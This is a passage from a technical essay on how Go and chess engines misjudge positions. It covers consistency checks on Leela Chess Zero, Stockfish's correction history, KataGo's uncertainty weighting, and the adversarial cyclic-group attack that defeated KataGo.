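The half-point margin also makes the errors look larger than they are. In one position from the C.11 subsets, Black played F16 and lost by 1.5 points instead of 0.5. A one-point mistake by White there would turn a win into a loss, changing the true value from 1 to 0. An evaluator with small, light-tailed errors in points would therefore be wrong about winning chances by nearly the full range, but only in games this close.

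An evaluator can also fail without producing any outliers. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, in which players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation on the binary heap sizes gives the winner, but if one heap is hidden, the others don't indicate who is winning. On larger boards the value network did no better than guessing, so it gave the search no useful guidance. Go is much easier for a network to evaluate, because part of a board usually indicates something about the whole. In the hardest puzzles, though, the last half point can depend on all the fights at once, so these puzzles are probably more like Nim than ordinary Go positions are.

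Chance alone could produce a peak followed by a fall of one or two puzzles. In a set of 22, one puzzle changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points. Husna writes that the rate varied "from 20% to 30%" over the five runs. If this means that the best and worst runs on the small sets were 20 to 30 points apart, a five-run average would have a standard error of about 4 to 6 points. If the true success rate were the same at all 11 search settings, the best average would then still come out 6 to 9 points above the mean.

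Some of this variation comes from KataGo's settings, most of which Husna left at their defaults. A later copy of the default file, *gtp_example.cfg*, shows that KataGo feeds the network randomly rotated or reflected boards and chooses its final move partly at random. With the usual formula and the listed temperature of 0.10, if two moves have 55% and 45% of the visits, KataGo plays the second about 12% of the time. Both kinds of randomness matter most when the moves look equally good, as they do in C.11.

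Chance can't explain everything, because a search that puts nearly all its visits on F11 will play F11 every time. A third possible cause is that most of the hard puzzles have only one or two winning moves. In artificial trees with so few good moves, Monte Carlo tree search can get worse with more visits even if the evaluator is perfect. The published curves can't separate these three causes. The evidence better fits a network that can't tell winning moves from losing ones than a search that finds rare, large overestimates, but C.11 could be a mild case of the latter.

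### What would settle it

Husna and Müller propose measuring the errors in KataGo's estimates of winning chances separately for winning and losing moves. If a program evaluated a position correctly, it would score winning moves near 1 and losing moves near 0, so similar scores for both would show that its evaluation was wrong.

This comparison would be most useful if made at every search setting. If search is finding overrated positions, the losing moves it chooses should score clearly above the winning moves, and the gap should widen as visits increase. If the network can't distinguish the moves, the two sets of scores should overlap at every setting, and the chosen move should change from run to run. The test should use winning chances without the bonus for points and turn off random move selection.

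It should also record which puzzles change from solved to unsolved, since an average doesn't show this. Suppose five of the 22 puzzles changed between two settings, all from solved to unsolved. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about once in 16 tries, so this result wouldn't be conclusive. A larger set of hard puzzles would help more than extra runs on the same 22. Husna and Müller suggest building one by following a narrow winning line from C.11, which the solver can label in seconds.

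The solver could also find the true results of positions inside KataGo's search tree, at least in the modified puzzles. Comparing these with the network's scores along the line after C5 would show whether the network keeps making the same mistake, and for how many moves.

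## Testing evaluators for contradictions without knowing the right answer

Exact solvers work only for small chess endings and for Go endgames that split into separate fights. In an ordinary middlegame nobody knows the result under perfect play, but the rules guarantee that some pairs of positions have the same result. When a player has only one legal move, for example, playing it can't change who should win. If an engine scores the positions before and after that move differently, at least one of the scores is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

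The two scores are *V* + *X*₁ and *V* + *X*₂, where *V* is the shared true value and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the errors. Their difference is *X*₁ − *X*₂, which does not depend on the unknown *V*. If the scores differ by *d*, at least one error has size *d*/2 or more. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it for programs whose correct output they can't look up.

### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

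Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero 0.29:

- **Forced move.** The score should stay the same after a player's only legal move.
- **Recommended move.** The score should stay about the same after the move that the engine itself rates best.
- **Position mirroring.** The score should stay the same if White and Black swap setups and the other side moves.
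- **Board transformation.** Without pawns or castling rights, a chessboard has no fixed orientation, so rotating or reflecting it should change nothing.

The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so the last check used 200,000 randomly generated pawnless positions with four pieces on each side. The difference recorded for each of these was the largest over seven transformations. Leela searched every position with 400 visits. The table gives the share of positions whose two scores differed by more than each amount, on Leela's scale from −1 to 1.

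| Check | >0.05 | >0.1 | >0.25 | >0.5 | >0.75 | >1.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Board transformation | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Disagreements above 0.5 are rare, but they occurred in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move it gave Black 0%, because White could now force mate.

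The low figures for position mirroring are probably due more to the input format than to good judgement. In Leela's classic format, the network receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a position and its color-swapped copy produce almost the same input. The code of lczerolens, a library for working with Leela's networks, has an input plane (an 8×8 grid of numbers) that marks when Black is to move.

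### How quickly large disagreements become rare

The shares above successive thresholds show how quickly disagreements become rarer as they get larger. The recommended-move check suits this best because it has many disagreements and only one difference per position. The next table compares its shares with three simple curves. The normal curve matches the share above 0.05, the exponential curve matches the shares above 0.05 and 0.1, and the power law's share falls by a factor of about seven each time the threshold doubles.

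| Disagreement above | Observed | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.95% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 1 in 11 billion | 0.006% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | practically 0 | 1 in 400 million | 0.03% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.009% |

The normal curve predicts no disagreements above 0.25 in 400,000 positions, but Leela had about 800. The exponential curve, which has the slowest decline that still counts as light-tailed, predicts about 25. In the other three checks, a normal curve matched to the observed share of disagreements above 0.05 also predicts none above 0.25, while Leela had about 1,200, 200 and 40.

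The power law fits well partly because its exponent, 2.8, was fitted to the same numbers. The smallest shares are also heavily rounded, so 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. Between neighboring thresholds in the other checks, the exponent ranges from 1.7 to 4.0. The data don't establish a particular power law, but the disagreements do have a heavy tail over the range that Fluri and colleagues measured. Because the scale is bounded, a heavy tail can only be shown over a limited range.

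The pooled disagreements would have the same heavy tail if Leela's errors were normally distributed in every position but ten times larger in a few sharp positions where one move decides the game. In the theory of selection, this is the case where noise depends on the position. It is no safer than heavy-tailed errors within each position, because a search through a sharp position evaluates many others like it.

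### The effect of more search

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search.

| Disagreement above | 1 visit | 100 visits | 400 visits | 1,600 visits | 3,200 visits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 19.5% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 32.9% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.07% | 0.03% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
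| 0.75 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.5% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

They describe the improvement as slow, since eight times as many visits (3,200 instead of 400) cut the number of failures only 3- to 6.6-fold. But search removed large disagreements faster than small ones. The first 100 visits cut the share of disagreements above 0.5 by a factor of 46 and the share above 0.05 by a factor of less than 2. From 100 to 3,200 visits, each doubling removed about 43% of the disagreements above 0.25 and 27% of those above 0.05. This is expected if most large errors are isolated.

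These searches are still tiny, since 3,200 visits take 0.04 seconds at AlphaZero's speed. The trend might not continue to the millions of visits an engine uses in a serious game.

Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish 15.1, giving it 81,000 nodes per position to match Leela's playing strength at 400 visits. On the recommended-move check, 1.1% of its disagreements were above 0.5. Stockfish reports a certain win or loss as soon as its score is high enough, which inflates the differences, so this figure doesn't show that its evaluator is worse than Leela's. Comparing Stockfish with itself at different node counts is more useful. With its older handcrafted evaluator, disagreements exceeded 0.5 in only 0.2% of positions at 4.1 million nodes, but in 1.2% at 81,000. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the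 evaluator.

### Contradictions that come from the search

A disagreement between two searched scores can come from the search instead of the evaluator. A 2023 article, *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reported many contradictions in Stockfish at a depth of 10 plies. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced the result, but when they searched 21,000 positions from real games to 20 plies, differences larger than about 0.3 pawns between a position and its left–right reflection almost disappeared. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, every contradiction went away once Stockfish searched deeply enough.

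They traced many of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes this order and therefore which lines Stockfish prunes. Among positions whose two evaluations had differed at 10 plies, forcing the same order on both versions reduced the difference to zero in 95% of the random positions and 64% of those from real games. At 20 plies, the same change removed only 10% of the differences in random positions and 5% in those from real games.

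For real positions searched to 20 plies, the remaining gaps had a median of 0.06, a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 7.11. In the 0.4% of positions where the gap reached 100 or more, Stockfish had always found a forced mate in one version and missed it in the other. Since a mate counts as a huge score, these outliers show whether a search found the mate and are little evidence of the evaluator's errors. Martin and colleagues conclude that the contradictions are a normal feature of the search and not faults worth fixing. That seems right for Stockfish at realistic depths, though two deep searches can also agree on a wrong score.

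### Errors that cancel

When two scores should be equal, the difference between them is the difference between their errors. If the errors are independent and normal, this difference has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of one error. If they are independent and heavy-tailed, a large difference is about twice as common as a large error in one score, since either score can be the outlier. If both scores contain the same error, the difference is zero, however large the error is.

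The shares therefore give a minimum for the error rate but no maximum. Every pair that disagrees by more than 0.25 contains at least one score that is off by more than 0.125. Leela had about 200 such pairs on the forced-move check, so at least about 200 of the 800,000 positions checked had an error that large.

These checks are most likely to miss persistent errors, which cancel when the two scores are compared. The forced-move and recommended-move checks compare positions one ply apart, so an error that lasts for ten plies is in both scores. Stockfish kept its score above +3 for more than 100 moves against Leela's fortress, and would probably have passed a recommended-move check at nearly every move. Mirroring can also miss an error that is in both scores. Several of the small endings in which search spoiled Leela's correct move came in color-swapped pairs. The engine went wrong in both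 copies, so the two scores may well agree.

Comparing a network's scores before and after a move can understate its error, even when the error begins to shrink at once. *Search-contempt* (2025) shows a chess position that the network scored at 0.004, about even, although search scored it at −0.82. After the next move, the network's score was −0.34. The two raw scores differ by 0.34, less than half of the first error.

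Some pairs are less equivalent than they appear. A left–right reflection puts the kings on files from which they can't castle, so the two positions match exactly only if neither side could castle in the original. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which applies this check to language models that score chess positions, had to remove castling rights in 349 of its 500 pairs. The recommended-move check has a smaller problem, which is that scores from different search depths are not directly comparable. *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation* (2017) found that scores of won positions tend to rise with deeper search and scores of lost ones tend to fall. Searching again after the recommended move looks about one ply further, which should produce some small differences even without a serious error.

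None of the published shares separate overestimates from underestimates, either, and overestimates are the errors that attract a search.

### Sampling and hunting

Fluri and colleagues chose their 400,000 positions without looking at Leela's scores, so the shares estimate how common disagreements are among middlegame positions from master games. If such a sample contains no disagreement above some size, the true rate of disagreements that large is probably below about 1 in 130,000. These estimates don't apply to positions inside a search tree, many of which no master would allow.

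They also deliberately searched for disagreements. A genetic algorithm started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and measured how much Leela's score changed when the board was rotated by 180 degrees. It kept the positions with the largest changes, swapped pieces between them, altered them slightly and repeated this for up to 20 generations before starting again. Each run covered 50,000 positions, as many as the random sample in the table, and Leela used 1,600 visits per position.

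| Method | >0.05 | >0.1 | >0.25 | >0.5 | >0.75 | >1.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random sample | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Hunt, first run | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Hunt, second run | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | <0.01% |
| Hunt, third run | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

The hunt found fewer small disagreements than the random sample, partly because it tested only one rotation per position. It found about 8 to 20 times as many disagreements above 0.75, though the random figure rests on only about five positions. These larger shares reflect what the hunt's algorithm collects, and a better algorithm would collect more. They don't mean that Leela's errors are more common than the random sample suggests.

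The genetic algorithm's success is evidence that large disagreements come in clusters, as Leela's mistakes in small endings do. The algorithm makes small changes to positions with large disagreements to find larger ones, and this beats chance only if similar positions tend to have similar errors.

Training can also include a hunt for errors. *Search-contempt* modifies MCTS so that self-play seeks out positions the network badly misjudges, and the next network can learn from them. Ordinary MCTS steers away from these positions, so they rarely enter the training data.

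### Pointless stones in Go

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for errors in Go programs by adding stones that don't matter. They took a position from a real game and added either one stone or one of each color inside territory that one side already controlled, leaving the same player to move. They used a stronger "examiner", KataGo's 40-block network with 800 simulations, to check that each stone changed the winning chances by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. To make the examiner more reliable, they also had it consider the best move from the original position.

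An altered position counted as a success if it exposed either a wrong score or a wrong move. A score was wrong if the tested program was within 0.15 of the examiner on the original position but off by at least 0.5 on the altered one. A move was wrong if the program played well in the original position but chose a move in the altered one that lowered its winning chances by at least 0.5.

A game had about 600,000 possible altered positions on average, too many to check with the examiner. Lan and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the end of each game. A stone that is useful late in the game would usually have been useful earlier too, so once they found one, they could skip it in earlier positions. They also ran the tested program first and used the examiner only if the program's new score was far from the examiner's score for the original position. This filter removed more than 99%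 of the candidates.

Across 99 games, KataGo without search gave a badly wrong score to at least one altered position in 99% of games when one stone was added, and in every game when two were added. It chose a losing move in 70% of games with one added stone and 92% with two. The next table covers KataGo with search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's forerunner, played against itself.

| Simulations | Wrong score, one stone | Wrong score, two stones | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, two stones |
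|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

These are percentages of games, and one failure among hundreds of thousands of altered positions is enough to include a game. With two stones and no search, Lan and colleagues evaluated an average of 6,152 positions per game before finding a badly wrong KataGo score. That suggests a rate of roughly one in several thousand, although neighboring positions share errors and they didn't check positions in random order. To find a wrong move, they needed 3,309 positions with 5 simulations, 6,666 with 10 and 12,466 with 25, so more search made failures rarer but didn't eliminate them.

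Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly recognized the added stones as pointless in 90% of them, and agreed on the rest after longer thought. They could confirm every wrong move by a network without search, but only 70% of those by programs with search, whose mistakes were subtler.

Go networks usually receive the recent moves along with the board, and Lan and colleagues found that many of the wrong moves came from relying too much on the latest one. In one example, after two pointless stones, KataGo missed a move that captured a large group. When the latest stone was a relevant one, its network found the move without any search. Averaging the network's move suggestions over two orderings of the recent moves cut the success rate of the one-stone attack from 84% to 58%, and of the two-stone attack from 100% to 89%. Part of this error should fade quickly as the search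 goes deeper, because an odd last move is no longer the latest one after another ply. With few simulations, though, the network may give the right move such a low probability that the search never tries it.

The examiner is itself a version of KataGo, so the method misses any error that the examiner still makes with 800 simulations and a hint. Lan and colleagues also could not steer an actual game towards the positions they found. That takes an opponent that plays the game, like those that other researchers trained against KataGo.

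## Errors that engines predict and correct while searching

An engine collects evidence about its evaluator's errors every time it searches. It scores a position before searching and again after examining the positions that follow. The difference between the two scores estimates the error in the first, treating the second as the true value. If errors were independent noise, the difference in one position would give no information about the error in the next.

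A small experiment on a Go forum suggests that an engine's errors tend to persist from one move to the next. In *On the accuracy of winrates*, Spight compared the winning chances that Leela Elf, a Go program, gave throughout one game at settings of 100K and 200K playouts (visits). He treated the differences as errors of the smaller search. After he subtracted the median, 68 differences were positive and 68 negative. In random order the sign would change about 68 times, but it changed only 50 times, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand games. In two stretches the sign stayed the same for 12 moves in a row. Spight attributes this to some lasting feature of the board that misled the smaller search. But this was a single game, and if the program reused part of its search tree from move to move, one lucky discovery could have affected several scores in a row.

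### Errors that similar positions share

A chess engine developer writes on Lichess that the same pattern occurs in chess, where the evaluator often makes roughly the same error in positions that share a feature such as the pawn structure. An engine can therefore learn the error from some of these positions and subtract it from the others.

Suppose that the errors of any two positions in such a group have a correlation of ρ, and that the engine has already observed *m* of them. The best correction for the next position is the average observed error multiplied by

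$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

and it removes a share *mρ*²/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) of the error's variance. With ρ = 0.1, a single observation justifies subtracting only a tenth of the observed error. Twenty observations justify subtracting 69% of their average, which removes about 7% of the variance. No number of observations can remove more than 10%, the part that the positions share. That is also the part that averaging over many positions leaves untouched. If ρ were zero, any correction would only add noise.

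KataGo's version is called subtree value bias correction. The search groups positions in its tree that follow the same last moves and have the same stones around the latest one. The same local exchange turns up in many branches, because the players can make other moves elsewhere on the board first. For each position *i* in a group, the search compares the network's score *V*ᵢ with the average score *Q*ᵢ of the *n*ᵢ visits to the positions after it. It then averages these gaps and subtracts a fraction β of the result from each network score:

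$$B=\frac{\sum_i n_i^{\alpha}(V_i-Q_i)}{\sum_i n_i^{\alpha}},\qquad V_i'=V_i-\beta B.$$

The constant α lies between 0 and 1, so heavily searched positions count more, but less than in proportion to their visits. If the search finds in one branch that a group of stones dies after a certain exchange, the correction lowers the scores in other branches with the same exchange before the search has worked out the capture there.

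KataGo's release notes *New Neural Net Architecture!* estimate the gain at 20 to 50 Elo points with a few thousand playouts per move. KataGo still used the method in October 2025, but a release that month stopped applying it to positions that follow a pass, because it was grouping positions with nothing distinctive in common. The same release added an experimental cache for people who analyse games interactively. If KataGo finds a good move it had overlooked, the cache makes it more likely to find that move again when the user steps back to an earlier position.

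### Stockfish's correction history

Stockfish keeps a table of past errors, an idea its developers took from the chess engine Caissa. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* describes the first version, which has one entry for each pawn structure. When Stockfish finishes searching a position, it subtracts the static evaluation (the evaluator's score without search) from the search result, multiplies the difference by a factor that grows with search depth, and uses the product to update the entry. Whenever it evaluates a position with the same pawn structure, it adds the entry divided by 32 to the static evaluation.

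Stockfish doesn't update the table when a capture was good enough to end the search early. The difference then probably comes more from the capture than from any lasting feature of the pawns.

The correction can't exceed 32 of Stockfish's internal units, about a tenth of a pawn, and a single search result can contribute at most half of that. The table can therefore remove small shared errors but can't turn a false win into a draw. It would also have been little help against Leela's fortress, because the table is updated from the difference between the static evaluation and the search result, and an error that persists through billions of nodes of search produces no such difference.

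The first version passed its test after 128,672 fast games. Stockfish's developers use sequential tests, which stop as soon as the results clearly favor one of two hypotheses, in this case no gain or a gain of 2 points on a normalised Elo scale. The length of the test implies a gain of about 1.2 ordinary Elo points, assuming that results varied as much from game to game as in later Stockfish tests. This estimate is probably a little high, because a test that stops on success tends to stop when the results have been better than average by chance.

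Developers then looked for other features shared by positions with similar errors. *Dev Builds » 20240909-1543* (Xu, 2024) added a second table, indexed by the material on the board, and eight days later *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901* (Xu, 2024) added three more, for major pieces (queens and rooks), minor pieces (bishops and knights) and everything except pawns. *Dev Builds » 20250126-2141* (Novák, 2025) removed the major-piece table and slightly increased the weight of the others. That October, *Dev Builds » 20251005-0725* (FauziAkram, 2025) made the size of the update depend on the type of evaluation error.

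By the end of 2025, Stockfish's search threads shared the corrections they had learned, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359* (2025). A single table has since replaced the separate ones for pawns, minor pieces and non-pawn pieces, and tobi437a removed the leftover code (*Dev Builds » 20260519-1642*, 2026). Tables indexed by recent moves, which resemble KataGo's groups, were still in use in August 2026, when Paprzycki made them faster to read (*Dev Builds » 20260810-1301*, 2026).

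Elo gains in Go and chess aren't comparable, but both engines became stronger by using the error in one position to predict the error in another, which would be impossible if errors were independent.

### Predicting how large an error will be

Stockfish also uses the correction history to estimate how reliable a score is. In futility pruning, the engine stops searching a position if its static evaluation exceeds a threshold by some margin, on the assumption that the opponent would avoid the position. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*, made this margin depend on the correction history, so that Stockfish prunes more cautiously where its evaluator has needed larger corrections. The modified version won 141,957 of 545,504 games and lost 140,885, a gain of about 0.7 Elo.

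KataGo's network has a separate output for the size of its own error. The final result of the game would be a poor standard for this, because it would count reasonable uncertainty as error. KataGo's training therefore uses a running average of the search's scores over the next few moves:

$$\bar v_t=(1-r)\sum_{k\ge 0} r^k q_{t+k}.$$

Here *q* at *t* + *k* is the search's score *k* moves later, and *r*, between 0 and 1, determines how far ahead the average extends. One output of the network learns to predict this average, and another learns to predict the squared gap between that prediction and the average. The square root of the second output is the predicted error *u*. This error should be small in a quiet position, where scores hardly change from move to move, and large when a fight is about to be decided. Since version 1.12.0, KataGo's analysis mode has reported predicted errors of this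 kind for both the winning chances and the score in points.

The search then gives each visit a weight

$$w=\frac{c}{u+c/w_{\max}},$$

and the average for a move becomes Σ*wv*/Σ*w*, where *v* is the network's score. The constant *c* sets the scale, and the weight approaches its maximum as the predicted error approaches zero.

It is uncertain how much this adds to KataGo's strength. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (2021), lightvector credited that version's search improvements with roughly 75 Elo points using the same network, but didn't divide the figure among the individual changes. According to KataGo's release notes, half of the gain might also apply to older or smaller networks, although nobody had tested this. Older networks lack some of the newer outputs, so up to half of the gain may depend on predictions like *u*, which would put the contribution of uncertainty weighting below 40 points.

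### Normal errors of different sizes

Errors vary in size from position to position, so their overall distribution can have a much heavier tail than the distribution for any one position. Suppose that errors are normally distributed in each position, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in the 90% of positions that are quiet and 0.15 in the 10% that are sharp. The standard deviation over all positions is then 0.055. The table compares this mixture with a single normal distribution of the same standard deviation.

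| Evaluator too high by more than | Quiet and sharp positions mixed | One normal distribution |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 0.015% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 1 in 34 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 23,000 | practically 0 |

Nearly all the large errors come from sharp positions. The mixture of two normal distributions is still light-tailed, because its tail eventually falls as fast as that of the wider one. If error sizes vary continuously across positions, the tail can be formally heavy. For example, if 1/σ² follows a gamma distribution across positions, the pooled errors follow a Student-t distribution. With errors of this kind, choosing the highest estimate helps at first but hurts as the number of estimates grows.

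Knowing which positions are sharp removes much of this tail. With *c* = 0.25 and a maximum weight of 8, a correct error prediction gives a quiet position a weight of 4.1 and a sharp one a weight of 1.4. If a move is judged on 10 independent scores drawn at random from the mixture, the plain average is too high by more than 0.05 in 0.62% of cases, and the weighted average in 0.006%. For 100 scores, 10 of them sharp, weighting reduces the standard error from 0.0055 to 0.0035. A plain average would need two and a half times as many visits to match that.

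The calculation assumes that the predicted errors are correct and that the scores' errors are independent. Weighting doesn't reduce an error that all the scores share, and it gives extra weight to positions where the network is wrong but predicts a small error, as in the attacks on KataGo. Weighting can also bias the average. If a promising attack leads mostly to sharp positions, the weighted average depends more on the few quiet lines in which the opponent defends easily.

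### Inferring the shape of errors from two averages

Researchers rarely publish the full distribution of an evaluator's errors, but they often report the mean squared error and the mean absolute error. If the errors are normal with mean zero, the root mean squared error is 1.25 times the mean absolute error, whatever the variance. If they follow a Laplace distribution with mean zero, which has exponential tails on both sides, the ratio is 1.41.

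Cazenave (2024), in *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms*, trained a Go network on a million KataGo self-play games. On 50,000 positions from other such games, the network had a mean squared error of 0.0334 and a mean absolute error of 0.117. Its root mean squared error was therefore 0.183, or 1.56 times its mean absolute error.

What the reported errors mean depends on what the network was trained to predict. Cazenave describes the value label as close to 1 if White wins and close to 0 if Black wins, which could mean either the game's result or KataGo's estimate from search. Suppose that the labels are results, exactly 0 or 1, and that White wins a share *p* of the games in which the network gives White a chance of *p*. The mean squared error for those positions is then *p*(1 − *p*), and the mean absolute error is twice as large, 2*p*(1 − *p*).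 A squared error of 0.0334 would go with an absolute error of 0.067, but the reported absolute error is 0.117. The network would also have to be about 97% sure of the winner in a typical position, openings included. The labels are therefore probably search estimates.

In that case, the ratio of 1.56 is evidence that the errors vary more in size than one normal distribution allows, but not that they have a heavy tail. The ratio would also be 1.56 if the network were exactly right in 36% of positions and had normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.23 in the rest. Late positions with a clear winner come close to having no error, because the network and the search both score them near 0 or 1.

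The errors that matter most for selection also barely affect the ratio. If one position in 1,000 were a false win with an error of 0.99, removing all of them would only lower the ratio from 1.56 to 1.55. The ratio also doesn't separate overestimates from underestimates. Because the labels come from KataGo, any mistake that the new network has learned from KataGo's search counts as a correct answer.

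### Noise in the training results

AlphaZero's network learns to predict game results, and these value labels add noise of their own. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (Cheng, Tsai et al., NeurIPS 2025) measures this noise by the label change rate, the chance that two independent games from the same position end differently. For a position with winning chance *p*, the rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% in an even position and 9.5% when one side wins 95% of the time.

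They start with a rate calculated from the search's value and use Bayesian inference to update it as results come in. Their estimates had a root-mean-square error of 0.02 against the observed rates. During self-play, the program returns to positions with a high rate and continues from them with moves that the search ranked just below its first choice. These runners-up are good candidates because, when a deeper search changed the best move, the new one was among the top three runners-up 79% of the time. Training then averages the results of the different continuations. In an even position, averaging ten independent results would reduce the standard deviation of the label from 0.5 to 0.16, though these continuations start with different moves and so don't all have the same expected result.

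*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* reports that its method improved sample efficiency, the strength gained from a given amount of training data, by 58.5% early in training on 9×9 Go and by 47.3% late in training on 19×19 Go. Ten variations per game worked best.

A high label change rate doesn't mean that the evaluator is wrong. A balanced position has the highest possible rate even if the network scores it at exactly 0.5. The rate can also be close to zero for a position that the network badly misjudges, if every game from there ends the same way. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, 2026) targets the evaluator's mistakes more directly by starting training games from the positions where they are largest.

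KataGo's developers do something similar by hand with errors that the search doesn't find. In the same forum thread, lightvector asked players to send in standard corner sequences that KataGo misjudges. About once a month he adds such positions to training, where KataGo plays games from them and learns from the results. Finding the right position to send can be difficult, because KataGo sometimes rejects a move only because it misjudges a later one in the same sequence.

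## The cyclic-group attack on KataGo

Players can only send in misjudged positions they notice. For about three years after KataGo came out in 2019, enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse their games, apparently without noticing its worst known error. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found it by training a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

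### A ring of stones

In Go, stones of one color that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the whole group by filling its last liberty. A cyclic group forms a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. If the opponent also surrounds the ring from outside, its owner has to capture some of the surrounding or enclosed stones before the ring's liberties run out. Even beginners can usually see this, but KataGo's evaluator scores such a ring as safe almost until it is captured.

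Wang and colleagues analyse one game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. Before move 10 it estimated its winning chances at above 90%, which was reasonable because its opponent had opened badly. At move 20 the opponent started a small group that looked dead, and from move 74 it slowly surrounded the ring of black stones enclosing that group. Until move 189 Black could have saved the ring with a simple move. After that the ring and the game were lost, but play continued for another 109 moves.

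KataGo's score typically stays above 99% for most of such a game. It then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

With perfect play, Black was winning until move 189, so the 99% estimate was correct up to then. It was wrong from the move that doomed the ring until the estimate collapsed. In 25 games that KataGo lost while searching 10 million visits per move, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. The estimate was wrong for much longer as a forecast of KataGo's own results against this opponent.

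### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues' adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training and play it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights. KataGo's network, the strongest at the time, did not change during the adversary's training. The adversary's network started from random weights and was much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40.

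Unlike AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself, the adversary learned from games against KataGo, and only from its own moves in them. When its tree search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it sampled a move from KataGo's policy network instead of searching for the best reply, as AlphaZero does.

A random network loses nearly every game to KataGo and has little to learn from, so the adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger one. After the strongest network without search, it played the same network with 2 visits, then 4 visits, and so on up to 131,072.

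An earlier adversary used a simpler trick, getting KataGo to pass while far ahead. This ended the game, and the computer scoring rules then awarded the unfinished board to the adversary. After KataGo's last move, its network put its winning chance above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points, when KataGo was one pass away from losing by about 86. The error in winning chance was nearly the largest possible, but with 32 visits KataGo no longer fell for the trick, presumably because the search reached the end of the game and found the exact result.

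Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary. By about 220 million training steps it was beating KataGo without search, mostly by attacking large groups that it could capture almost at once. It still won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps it relied mainly on the cyclic-group attack, but it struggled against search until nearly 500 million. Wang and colleagues suspect that its traps closed too quickly, since the attacks that worked against search left at least three moves between the fatal mistake and the capture. The adversary began to win once its traps got longer, so training against more search selected for errors that take more moves to punish.

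### Win rates by search budget

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo plays better than any human from about 128 visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games played at that setting, the attack's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even at the low end KataGo would still lose more often than it won.

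Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 processor), about 14% of what KataGo's network had needed. An earlier version from the same run, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits.

The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and on a public Go server it ranked at about beginner level after more than 2,300 games. Its wins against KataGo therefore come from KataGo's error, not its own strength.

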